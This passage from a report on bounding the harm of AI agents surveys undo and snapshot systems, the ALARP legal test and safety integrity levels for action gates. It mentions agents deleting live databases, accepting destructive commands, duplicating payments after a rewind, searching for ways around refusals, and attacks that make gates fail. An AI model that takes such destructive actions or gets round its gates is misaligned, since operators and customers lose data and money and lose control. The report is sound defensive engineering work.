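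How long an action stays reversible therefore depends partly on how soon somebody builds on it. That may take weeks for a private file but less than a second in a busy shared database. Waghmare and Sufi always let the other person finish before starting the undo, so they did not test what happens when the two overlap. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents work concurrently, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with all the others.

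The same action can also be reversible in one program and not in another. The researchers closed and reopened a browser tab containing unsaved text. In the versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox restored text in a simple text box but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in a richer editor. An operator who relies on an undo needs to test it in the setting where the agent will work.

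### From sagas to snapshots

Database researchers faced a similar problem in the 1980s with long transactions, which lock parts of the database and delay other users. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. The database guarantees that either all of the short transactions finish or compensating transactions amend those that have finished. If a travel agency's system has booked a flight and a hotel but finds no car, it cancels the hotel and the flight. Other users can see and act on each booking before the saga ends, so the cancellations compensate for the bookings without restoring the original state.

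Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, later tried to make the agent itself avoid irreversible effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines a state's reachability as the highest probability of ever getting there under any strategy the agent could follow. The agent loses reward when its action makes states less reachable than if it had done nothing. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can never again reach a state in which the vase is whole. The penalty discourages irreversible effects but does not undo them, and a large enough reward can outweigh it, so the method sets no cap on harm.

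Most recent systems return to the database tradition of undoing changes from outside the model. The need for this is clear from 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, which Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. At least some data was permanently lost in 40 percent of the cases where they could tell whether the user was able to recover it.

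Their remedy, a file system called YoloFS, keeps every change in a staging area until the user commits it. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and return to an earlier snapshot, but it cannot commit its own changes. The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly destroyed or overwrote files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the damage as normal, for example when a deployment script deleted the folder with the source code. The original files were still intact, so the user could reject the changes.

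The original files stayed protected in all 11 tasks, and this did not depend on the agent's judgement. The protection ends when the user commits, so a user who approves a long list of changes without reading it loses the benefit. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, which made a missing file easy to spot. Undoing changes does nothing about secrets the agent has already read, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads files in protected places.

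Several other systems give agents a private copy to work on. *Aegis OS* (2026) lets an agent edit its copy freely and requires approval only when changes leave that copy. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) lets an agent explore several alternatives side by side and copies a file only when one of them first changes it. *DeltaBox* (2026) can quickly return an agent's workspace to an earlier state, but it can't undo changes on other companies' servers. A write to a remote database can be undone only if the service cooperates, for instance by holding the change back until the agent has finished.

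Whether an action can be undone also depends on what triggers the undo. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that takes a snapshot before each risky command, restores it if the command ends with an error, and discards it if the command succeeds. This repairs a failed installation, but it can't recover the wrong folder after a successful delete command, because the system has discarded the only copy.

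*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, in which a gate searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse the agent's proposed action before it is taken. The gate scores each step from 0 to 1, and the sequence gets the lowest of those scores. The gate refuses the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. The sequence is only a hypothesis, because the gate relies on rules that people wrote about each tool and doesn't test the recovery.

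The gate's refusals can lower task scores. In tests on τ²-bench, the gate raised scores in only eight of 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks it helped four of six models, all of them smaller ones, but on retail tasks it cut the score of gpt-oss-120B from 0.46 to 0.21. Task scores do not measure prevented harm, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the gains may come simply from blocking more actions.

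### Rewinding the agent but not the world

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause harm if the effects of its actions on the outside world remain. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays Bob $500 and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent pays again. A bank normally catches such repeats because both requests carry the same reference number. But the agent makes up a new number each time, so Bob receives $1,000. If Bob runs one of the services the agent uses, he can cause the crash on purpose and repeat it.

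In the experiments, all ten restored runs led to a duplicate action, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related faults in 12 widely used agent frameworks. In a second attack, a dishonest employee rewinds an agent to just after a manager approved deleting one customer's data, then uses the same approval to delete another's. The attack worked in both attempts when the server did not track used approvals, and failed when it did.

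The proposed remedy is to keep a log of irreversible actions that survives any restore, and to check each new action against it. This has not yet been built, and the check would use a language model, which can make mistakes. Rewinding an agent's long-term memory, as *ChronoMem* (2026) does, raises the same problem because it doesn't undo outside effects. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, and methods for reversing outside effects such as payments were even rarer.

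### Emails, leaks, deleted messages and trades

Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades messages to outsiders as hard to reverse, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action compensable if a further action can leave the world in an acceptable state, which would include an email that can be put right with a correction. The right class depends on the email. A correction fully repairs a wrong meeting time if it arrives before the meeting, but it cannot undo the disclosure of an attached medical record. Since a gate often cannot assess how much harm the contents could do, the strictest class is the safe choice for a harm bound. Holding emails in an outbox for ten minutes would make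 them restorable during that time, because no outsider would have received them yet.

Restoring data does not undo a leak, since the owner usually still has the original. A company can limit further damage by replacing a leaked password, but a patient cannot replace a leaked medical history. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports a theorem that neither reviewing actions nor being able to undo them can substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible. The agent should therefore have either no access to data whose disclosure would exceed the harm bound or no channel for sending them.

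Deleting a message doesn't undo the disclosure if someone has already read it, because the reader may remember it or have taken a screenshot. Waghmare and Sufi therefore keep such messages in R4 even where the sender can delete them. An operator who tested the undo by checking that the message had disappeared would wrongly conclude that the disclosure had been reversed.

A trade is easier to compensate, because the agent can usually make the opposite trade, but nobody knows the price in advance. If the agent buys 1,000 shares at $50 by mistake and sells them at $47, the error costs $3,000 plus fees. The most it can lose on the purchase is the $50,000 it paid, plus fees. If it sells borrowed shares by mistake, it has to buy them back at the later price, so the loss has no upper limit. Only the mistaken purchase comes close to meeting the condition for R2, a limited and knowable cost. The loss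 also depends on the size of the trade. Knight Capital could sell the shares it had bought by accident, but it still lost over $460 million.

### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

A task can be irreversible even when every step in it is reversible. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) describes an agent that deletes old backups and then updates a system. Deleting the backups does no harm while the system works, because the agent could make new ones. But if the update then fails, the agent has no backup to restore from. The same two actions would have been safe in the opposite order.

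Information can add up in the same way. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that details a person shares for separate tasks can reveal more when combined. An employer, a town and a date of birth may each be harmless, but together they can identify someone.

*SABER* (2026) tested coding agents in realistic project folders and found that a series of individually plausible actions led to harm in 21 percent of runs on average, with a range of 6 to 38 percent across models. Plausible actions are not always reversible, so the figure doesn't measure this problem exactly, but it suggests that checking actions one at a time misses a good deal of harm. Kang and colleagues' rule has this limitation when the gate checks each call separately, because it approves both deleting the backups and updating the system if each scores above 0.80. Waghmare and Sufi's gate considers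 earlier steps when data may leak, but somebody has to foresee each dangerous combination and write a rule for it.

Small risks also accumulate across unrelated actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the tool calls in a sample of nearly a million appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, warn that organisations often mistake a low error rate per action for a low total risk. If each of this agent's actions had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be 97 percent.

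Organisations can also gradually lose the ability to reverse course. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) argues that as a group of agents grows, it can remove, one by one, a supervisor's options for intervening. Suppose a company lets agents check its invoices, then pay them, then negotiate with suppliers. It could reverse each step at the time, but after two years the employees who knew the work have left. The company can still switch the agents off, but its invoices then go unpaid, and its harm bound has to include the resulting loss.

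## When a limited harm is acceptable: the ALARP test

A harm bound describes the worst that can happen, but not whether the operator should have reduced that harm. In July 2025, for example, "at most one whole database" was a true bound for Replit's agent, but the company could have separated live data from development data, and soon afterwards it did. British safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading explanation of that phrase comes from a court case about a death in a coal mine.

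### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, died when part of the side of an underground roadway fell on him. The rock had a hidden defect, and nobody had propped it. The law required the mine's owner, the National Coal Board, to make the roadway secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that if it had to support this roadway, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost far too much. In 1949 the Court of Appeal rejected this argument because only some roadways needed support and the Board had never worked out which ones.

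According to the judgment, before the accident the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may omit a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. An operator of AI agents could easily repeat the Board's mistake. Having a person approve all of an agent's 1,000 daily actions may cost far too much, but that does not justify omitting approval for the eight that are irreversible.

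The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, explains the test to its staff in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The duty-holder, whoever is legally responsible for the risk, must adopt every available measure except those it can show to be grossly disproportionate. In HSE's example, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not consider whether a duty-holder can afford a measure, so a small company has to meet the same standard as a large one.

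### Three regions of risk

The comparison alone sets no ceiling on risk, so a very dangerous plant could pass if every further improvement were expensive enough. HSE therefore applies the test within a framework that it first set out in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The framework distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and trust that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

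In 2001 HSE extended the framework to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It divides risks into three regions, with these boundaries for one person's yearly risk of death:

| Region | Workers | Members of the public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must stop or change, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | The activity may continue if the risk is ALARP |
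| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | HSE does not usually ask for more, but the legal duty remains |

The limit for the public is stricter because other people impose the risk on them. HSE calls the figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the yearly risk of death in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. The figures also have less legal force than the ALARP duty, because the duty is law and the framework is the regulators' policy.

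All these boundaries are for the risk of death. HSE offers no equivalent for a leaked medical record or a month's lost wages, so the operator of an office agent can use the three regions but not the numbers. Someone would first have to decide, for example, what yearly chance of a customer losing their savings is unacceptably high.

### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person is harmed, while societal risk also depends on how many people an event affects. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) points out that two accidents can pose the same individual risk even if one kills a single person and the other more than 100.

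The difference matters for agents because many customers may depend on the same model. Suppose a supplier's agents manage the records of a million customers, and each customer has a 1 in 1 million chance per year of losing them. If the failures are independent, one customer loses records each year on average. If the only possible failure is a fault that affects everyone at once, there is a 1 in 1 million chance each year that all the customers lose their records. Each customer's risk and the average number of losses are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a measure of how many customers a single event could affect.

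HSE expects duty-holders to consider both kinds of risk. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk there to be just tolerable after improvements.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards and since withdrawn, extended this single point to a line. The highest tolerable frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, reaching 1 in 100,000 per year for 1,000 deaths. For the same number of deaths, the broadly acceptable region begins at a frequency 100 times lower, or 1 in 10 million per year. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch for a frontier model, 1 in 10 million is unacceptable, which is much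 stricter than the line for chemical plants. But HSE cautions that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations.

### Established good practice

Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. HSE compares a company's precautions with relevant good practice, meaning standards it recognises as satisfying the law when properly applied. A company that departs from good practice must show that its own measures are at least as effective. Good practice applies however short the exposure, so if it requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be in place even when someone uses the machine for a minute. An equivalent rule for agents would require a gate for a ten-minute experiment as well as for a permanent deployment.

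There is little recognised good practice for agents so far. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI lacks the settled regulations and standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. Shared budget ledgers and file systems with a staging area exist mainly in research papers. Even if a few companies adopted them, they would not become the legal minimum, since HSE does not treat a high standard as good practice merely because some organisations meet it.

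For new technology, HSE tells duty-holders to follow whatever good practice exists and then consider what more they could do. Some good practice from ordinary software and finance applies to agents, such as backups, restricted passwords, separate test systems and spending limits. Beyond these, the operator has to work from first principles. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE reduced the task to two questions, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" To answer them, the operator has to list measures it would rather not adopt and give a reason for rejecting each one.

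Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a guide for inspectors of hazardous installations, duty-holders should adopt measures that look reasonable at first sight when the uncertainty is large or the worst case would affect many people. Inspectors apply the precautionary principle when there is good reason to think serious harm could occur and the science is too uncertain to justify rejecting a measure on cost. An operator therefore could not reject a gate merely because its agent is too new to have a record of failures.

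### A worked comparison

Suppose an operator could have a person approve an agent's large payments. The approval step would cost $40,000 a year and reduce the expected loss by $15,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP, the operator must adopt it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. Let C be the yearly cost, B the reduction in expected loss, and k the disproportion factor, the highest ratio of cost to benefit that the operator must still accept. The measure is required if

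C ≤ k × B.

With k = 3, the operator must spend up to $45,000, so the $40,000 approval step is required. If the step cost $60,000, it would not be. The answer depends heavily on the factor:

| Disproportion factor | Highest required cost | Approval at $40,000 | Approval at $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15,000 | Not required | Not required |
| 3 | $45,000 | Required | Not required |
| 10 | $150,000 | Required | Required |

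The factor of 3 is only an illustration. HSE does not define "gross" and says that no simple formula can determine what is ALARP. As reference points, its guide for inspectors gives a factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks that are almost broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary of the unacceptable region. Between these, inspectors use their judgement. They calculate a measure's ratio by dividing its cost per death prevented by a standard value of about £1 million, so a measure that costs £5 million per death prevented has a ratio of 5.

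An operator who uses the right factor can still get the wrong answer by leaving out savings, which count against the cost. If the $60,000 approval step also saved $18,000 a year in accounting work, its net cost would be $42,000 and a factor of 3 would require it. The order in which the operator considers measures can also matter. If an automatic filter costs $5,000 and removes $9,000 of the expected loss, only $6,000 is left for the approval step to remove. An operator who installed the filter first could then argue that $40,000 was too much to pay for the approval step. HSE's guide rules this out by requiring operators to compare all options with the same starting point and by not letting them choose a less protective option just because it is much cheaper.

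The estimate of the benefit, B, is the weakest part of the calculation. If half of the $15,000 benefit comes from failures too rare to appear in the operator's records, the operator will estimate only $7,500 and wrongly reject the $40,000 step. HSE acknowledges that estimates of how often accidents happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Using the test for money or data also extends it, because HSE is concerned only with risks to people. The extension is hard to justify when the operator bears the whole loss. A company that spends $40,000 to save $15,000 of its own money wastes $25,000 without protecting anyone. The case for a factor above 1 is stronger when the loss falls on customers who never agreed to the risk, especially if no payment could compensate for it, as with a leaked medical history. In that case, an operator using the test should count the customers' losses in B as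 well as its own.

### What a hard cap leaves open

A hard cap alone does not satisfy ALARP if a cheap measure would lower it. Suppose a purchasing agent needs at most $2,000 a week but pays from an account that holds $50,000. If an employee topped up the account every week, at a cost of $480 a year, the agent could never lose more than $2,000 at once. With a factor of 3, the operator must do this if it would reduce the expected loss by at least $160 a year. The lower balance would save $48,000 each time the agent emptied the account, so the operator must make the change if the chance of that happening is at least 1 in 300 per year.

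The ALARP calculation depends on how often the agent fails, although the cap itself does not. The operator needs at least a rough failure rate to show that lowering the cap further would cost too much. For very cheap measures a rough guess is enough, and adopting the measure would often be quicker than arguing about it.

Conversely, a risk can be ALARP without a hard cap on the harm. Nobody can state the maximum damage an agent's emails to customers could do, but the operator can hold messages in an outbox, limit who receives them and block confidential attachments. If every further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, and the remaining risk is not in the unacceptable region, the operator has met the test, even though a single email might still cause an enormous loss.

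A risk can also stop being ALARP while the cap stays the same. Duty-holders must keep reviewing their precautions because new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable. If a formally verified gate had the same benefit as the approval step, and AI cut its cost from $60,000 to $40,000 a year, an operator using a factor of 3 could no longer justify leaving it out.

### When severity has no limit

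The comparison becomes difficult when the possible harm is the end of humanity. If a measure lowers the probability of a catastrophe by d, and the severity of the catastrophe is S, the benefit B is d × S. If S is infinite, B is infinite for any d above zero. Feakins and colleagues note that if deploying a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in a conventional risk assessment would appear to be infinite.

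They reply that ALARP eases the difficulty, because whoever is responsible for the risk may deploy the system once the sacrifice needed to reduce the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But if the harm is infinitely severe, any reduction in its probability is an infinite benefit, and no finite sacrifice is disproportionate to that. Applied literally, the test would require every measure that lowered the probability at all, including never deploying the model. The reply works only if somebody has already assigned the harm a finite severity or decided to ignore very small probabilities.

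If the severity is finite, the ALARP test gives an answer, but it is hardly usable. At £1 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would count as a loss of £8 quadrillion. A measure that lowered the probability of that loss by 1 in a billion would be worth £8 million, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £80 million on it. Nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of such an event. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of 1,000, the required spending could be £80,000 or £80 billion.

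Ignoring small probabilities has some basis in law, since the duty covers only risks that are reasonably foreseeable and not insignificant. However, a developer that publishes research on how its models might escape control would struggle to call that risk unforeseeable. HSE also believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable because their consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". These risks belong in the top region of its framework, where a duty-holder cannot defend a risk by the cost of reducing it.

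The reply is more convincing as practical advice. A developer does not need to put a price on human extinction to ask what more it could do. It can also rank measures by how much each one lowers the probability per dollar, because any finite severity is the same for all of them and cancels out. But the developer cannot determine from a ranking when it has done enough, which is what ALARP is supposed to settle.

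A hard cap on severity removes the difficulty. With a cap of $1 million, lowering the probability of the worst case by 1 in 10,000 is worth at most $100, and a factor of 3 would require spending no more than $300 on it. The ALARP comparison is therefore workable for an agent whose losses have a credible cap, but the argument for a model that might help someone cause a pandemic has to rest on a limit on probability or on a decision not to deploy.

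### Disputed targets

British engineers and officials disagree about how well the framework works even in the industry it came from. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent group commissioned by the prime minister, concluded in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that ALARP sometimes leads to demands for ever lower risks even when the benefit is negligible.

One of its examples starts from the boundary of 1 in 1 million. The standard model of radiation harm assumes a 5 percent risk of death per sievert, a unit of radiation dose. Dividing 1 in 1 million by 5 percent gives 0.02 millisieverts, which ONR uses as its yearly benchmark for people living near a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives more than 100 times that dose each year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and one transatlantic flight adds four times the benchmark. ONR does not require sites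 to meet the benchmark where that is not reasonably practicable, but the taskforce argues that such targets push companies towards eliminating the risk. The 2006 revision of ONR's principles lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen. A regulator that based its targets for agents on each year's best results would likewise tighten them whenever those results improved.

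The taskforce also wants to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, notes that the UK's highest court criticised the existing test in 2011 as "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Nail's law firm had proposed the new wording to the taskforce. If "proportionate" came to mean a factor close to 1, the test would no longer require the $40,000 approval step.

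The UK government promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, and aimed to settle the changes by the end of 2026. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports an assessment that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late by late September. A safety case for an agent should therefore state which disproportion factor it uses and why, because "the ALARP test" does not identify one.

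Stanley and colleagues, who are risk consultants, find that companies often misapply the targets, making them either too strict or too lenient. Some wrongly believe that if the limit on individual risk is 1 in 100,000, the limit for ten people must be 1 in 1 million. A person's individual risk does not depend on how many others are exposed. Others use limits on individual risk for accidents that could kill many people, where a societal limit would usually be much stricter.

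Another mistake is to apply a limit on total risk to each accident separately. The HSE limits on individual risk cover all the hazards a person faces from the work, so the target for any single accident has to be lower. If an agent could harm a customer in 20 ways, each with a yearly chance just under 1 in 10,000, each would appear to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, but the total risk could be almost 1 in 500. Stanley and colleagues see such errors most often when engineers work out how reliable a protective system must be. A target that is too lenient leaves people underprotected, while one that is too strict makes the company pay for more reliability than it needs.

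## Safety integrity levels: how reliable the limiting mechanism must be

A hard cap holds only while the limiting mechanism works, so a safety case also has to state how often that mechanism may fail. Engineers express this with safety integrity levels (SILs), four grades in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. A level applies to a safety function, which is one specific protective task, such as refusing any refund larger than the payment. It does not apply to a whole system, so "a SIL 2 agent" has no meaning under the standard. A level also does not measure how severe the harm would be. It states only how rarely the function may fail:

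| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A demand is a time when the function has to act. For a gate, a demand is an action it must refuse. According to a reference poster from PR electronics, an industrial instrument maker, the per-demand column applies to functions that face less than one demand a year, and the hourly column applies to those that face more.

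Using the wrong column can make a gate look far better than it is. Suppose the refund agent proposes one excessive refund a day, and its gate misses 1 in 20,000 of them. The gate handles 365 demands a year, so the hourly column applies. It lets an excessive refund through about once in 55 years, or about twice in a million hours, which is only SIL 1. Under the per-demand column, the same gate would reach SIL 4.

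The bands are also wide. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train maker Alstom, describes SIL 4 as one failure every 100,000 years. That is roughly right for the strict end of the band, but at the lenient end a SIL 4 function may fail once every 11,400 years.

### From tolerable risk to a required level

Engineers set the target level after analysing the hazards, as the ILO Encyclopaedia explains. They estimate how often the harm would occur without the safety function and compare this with the frequency they have decided to tolerate. The highest permissible chance of failure per demand is

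tolerable frequency / unprotected frequency.

Suppose a maintenance agent would delete a company's live database once every two years if nothing stopped it, and the company tolerates one such loss in 1,000 years. The gate can fail on at most 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of demands, or 1 in 500, which requires SIL 2. If the company also has backups that prevent permanent loss in nine cases out of ten, the gate can fail on 1 in 50 demands, and SIL 1 is enough. But the company can count the backups only if they survive whatever causes the gate to fail, and an agent that can delete the database may also have access to the backups.

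Severity affects this calculation through the tolerable frequency. A company would tolerate losing a test database much more often than losing its customers' records, so a gate that is reliable enough for the database might not be reliable enough for the records.

The unprotected frequency is a problem for agents because it depends on how the model behaves. IEC 61508 limits how low engineers may estimate this frequency. Unless they have built the ordinary control system to the standard, they may not claim that it has dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). An operator who believed that an agent would try to delete the database only once a century would still have to plan for an attempt every 11 years.

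An operator who does not trust the model at all can leave the unprotected frequency out of the calculation. The gate's dangerous failures then have to be as rare as the tolerable harm. One failure in 1,000 years is about 1.1 in 10 million hours, which is again SIL 2, but this requirement is much stricter than allowing 1 failure in 500 demands. If a gate missed 1 in 10,000 forbidden commands at random, an agent that kept trying would have a 63 percent chance of getting one through within 10,000 attempts. For an untrusted model, the gate's rule therefore has to work on every input, leaving only breakdowns of the gate itself to count.

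Those breakdowns need not be dangerous. If only the gate holds the payment credentials, as in Chen's design, a gate crash stops all payments and the company loses some work. If the agent holds the credentials and the gate only monitors, as at Knight Capital, a gate crash removes the limit.

### Guarding the model instead of trusting it

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes two ways to justify confidence in a system that contains AI. In the "trustworthiness" approach, developers try to show that the AI component itself behaves well, through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. In the "dependability" approach, they rely on the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that they can assure by established methods. Most real designs combine the two.

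Their clearest example of the dependability approach is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain part of the airspace. An AI system flies it, but a conventional navigation system checks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. The safety argument then doesn't depend on how well the AI flies.

The guard can often be much simpler than the system it guards. A companion paper by Bloomfield and Rushby, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), points out that a protection system can keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits by measuring a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without a detailed picture of the core. A spending ledger needs even less information, because it only compares a total with a limit. The paper also criticises AI developers for relying on adjustments to the model itself for safety, which it likens to "the fox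 guarding the henhouse".

A simple guard can be too crude, however. A self-driving car might have an emergency brake that uses no machine learning, but it would not prevent every kind of accident, and braking often without good reason is also dangerous. The main driving system also has to avoid manoeuvres that are safe but would set off the brake. An agent's gate has similar drawbacks, such as the blocked orders in the budget experiments. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several specialised guards, each for a narrow range of conditions, together with a reliable way to detect which conditions apply. Detecting them is fairly easy for an office agent, since the tool it calls already shows whether it is issuing a refund or changing a database.

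### When the gate has to judge meaning

This approach is weakest when the guard itself needs machine learning. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a self-driving car, an ordinary program can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit a pedestrian, but only if the car has detected the pedestrian, which relies on machine learning. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman walking her bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, so it never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfect check on the car's planned movements would have relied on the same faulty information.

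An office agent's gate is hard to show reliable when the limit depends on meaning. A program can check that a refund does not exceed the payment, but it cannot decide whether an email is misleading or reveals a trade secret. If a language model makes that decision, a safety case can assign the gate a high safety integrity level only by showing that the model is reliable, which the gate was supposed to make unnecessary. An operator can limit the consequences with rules that do not depend on meaning, such as an approved list of recipients, but those rules also block some harmless emails.

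A gate may also fail because it lacks information, which a better model would not fix. The same command to delete a table is harmless in a development database and disastrous in a live one, so a gate that sees only the command cannot reliably get both cases right. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested this with commands to industrial machines. One command was to set a machine's speed to 100 revolutions per minute, which is safe unless somebody is interrupting a protective light beam.

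The researchers gave four fairly small open models 15 pairs of cases in which the same command should be allowed in one case and refused in the other. Without the machine's current state, no model could reliably tell the cases apart, even when it had the safety rules. One model allowed every command and another refused every command. When given the state, the models got both answers right in 0, 4, 11 and 13 of the 15 pairs. An ordinary program that applied the rules got all 15 pairs right, but this was not an independent test because the same rules had defined the correct answers.

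The experiment is too small to show how often language models make such mistakes, and larger models might do much better once they have the state. But without the state, no model can distinguish between cases whose inputs are identical. A gate therefore needs the relevant facts from a source that the agent cannot alter. Once it has them, a short program may be able to decide without a language model.

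### What testing can establish

Suppose a gate fails with probability p on each demand, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for small p,

p ≈ 3/n.

This is where the earlier figure of 30,000 clean test tasks for a limit of 1 in 10,000 comes from. The same calculation works for hours of operation. To show with 95 percent confidence that a function meets at least the lenient end of each band, a tester would need:

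| Level | Demands without a failure | Operation without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 34,000 years |

A single failure along the way would raise these numbers considerably.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot validate the extremely low failure rates required of some safety-critical software. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before testing, then after n hours without a failure, the chance of another m hours without one is n/(n + m). Under this assumption, a system that has worked for a year has only an even chance of working through the next year, and a 1 in 11 chance of working through the next ten. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing an airliner's critical functions, which are allowed to fail only about once in a billion hours,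 would take more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once.

Software gates are easier to test in bulk because a computer can send a small gate 30,000 requests in minutes, and an operator can run thousands of copies at once. But the requests still have to be a random sample of real use, since sending one harmless request 30,000 times provides almost no evidence. Testers also need a reliable way to decide whether each answer was right.

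The calculation assumes that requests arrive at random, so it doesn't hold when an adversary chooses them. Suppose a gate fails only when a deletion command contains a certain rare character, which occurs in 1 of 100,000 ordinary requests. The gate would probably pass 30,000 random tests, but an attacker who discovered the character could put it in every deletion command and make the gate fail every time. An agent that searches for ways around a refusal can have the same effect, even if no malicious person is involved.

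A model update can also invalidate the figures. If the operator tested the agent as a whole, the count of clean tests restarts at zero, because the old results describe a different model. If the operator tested only the gate, the results still describe the same gate, but the new model might send it different requests, such as database commands in a form that the old model never used. A formal proof that covers every possible request avoids both problems if its specification is correct.

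### Confidence from the way engineers build software

A given amount of testing supports a claim about a longer period of use when engineers already have good reason to think a program contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical method for combining that confidence with test results. If engineers are 95 percent confident that a system has no faults, n hours of clean operation make another 10n hours without a failure likely. A developer who needs confidence for the first 100,000 hours of use could therefore test for 10,000 hours, which takes ten copies about six weeks. The record from the first year of use then supports a claim about a longer second period, and so on. The method depends on future use resembling past use, so developers must still address software updates and new kinds of attack separately.

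The initial confidence has to come from how engineers designed and built the system. Hardware wears out more or less at random, so a manufacturer can measure how often a type of relay fails. Software does not wear out, and Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that its failures are systematic, meaning that they come from design faults and only a design change removes them. For example, two parts of a program may change the same stored value at the same time. If a thousand copies contain that fault, all of them can fail in the same circumstances.

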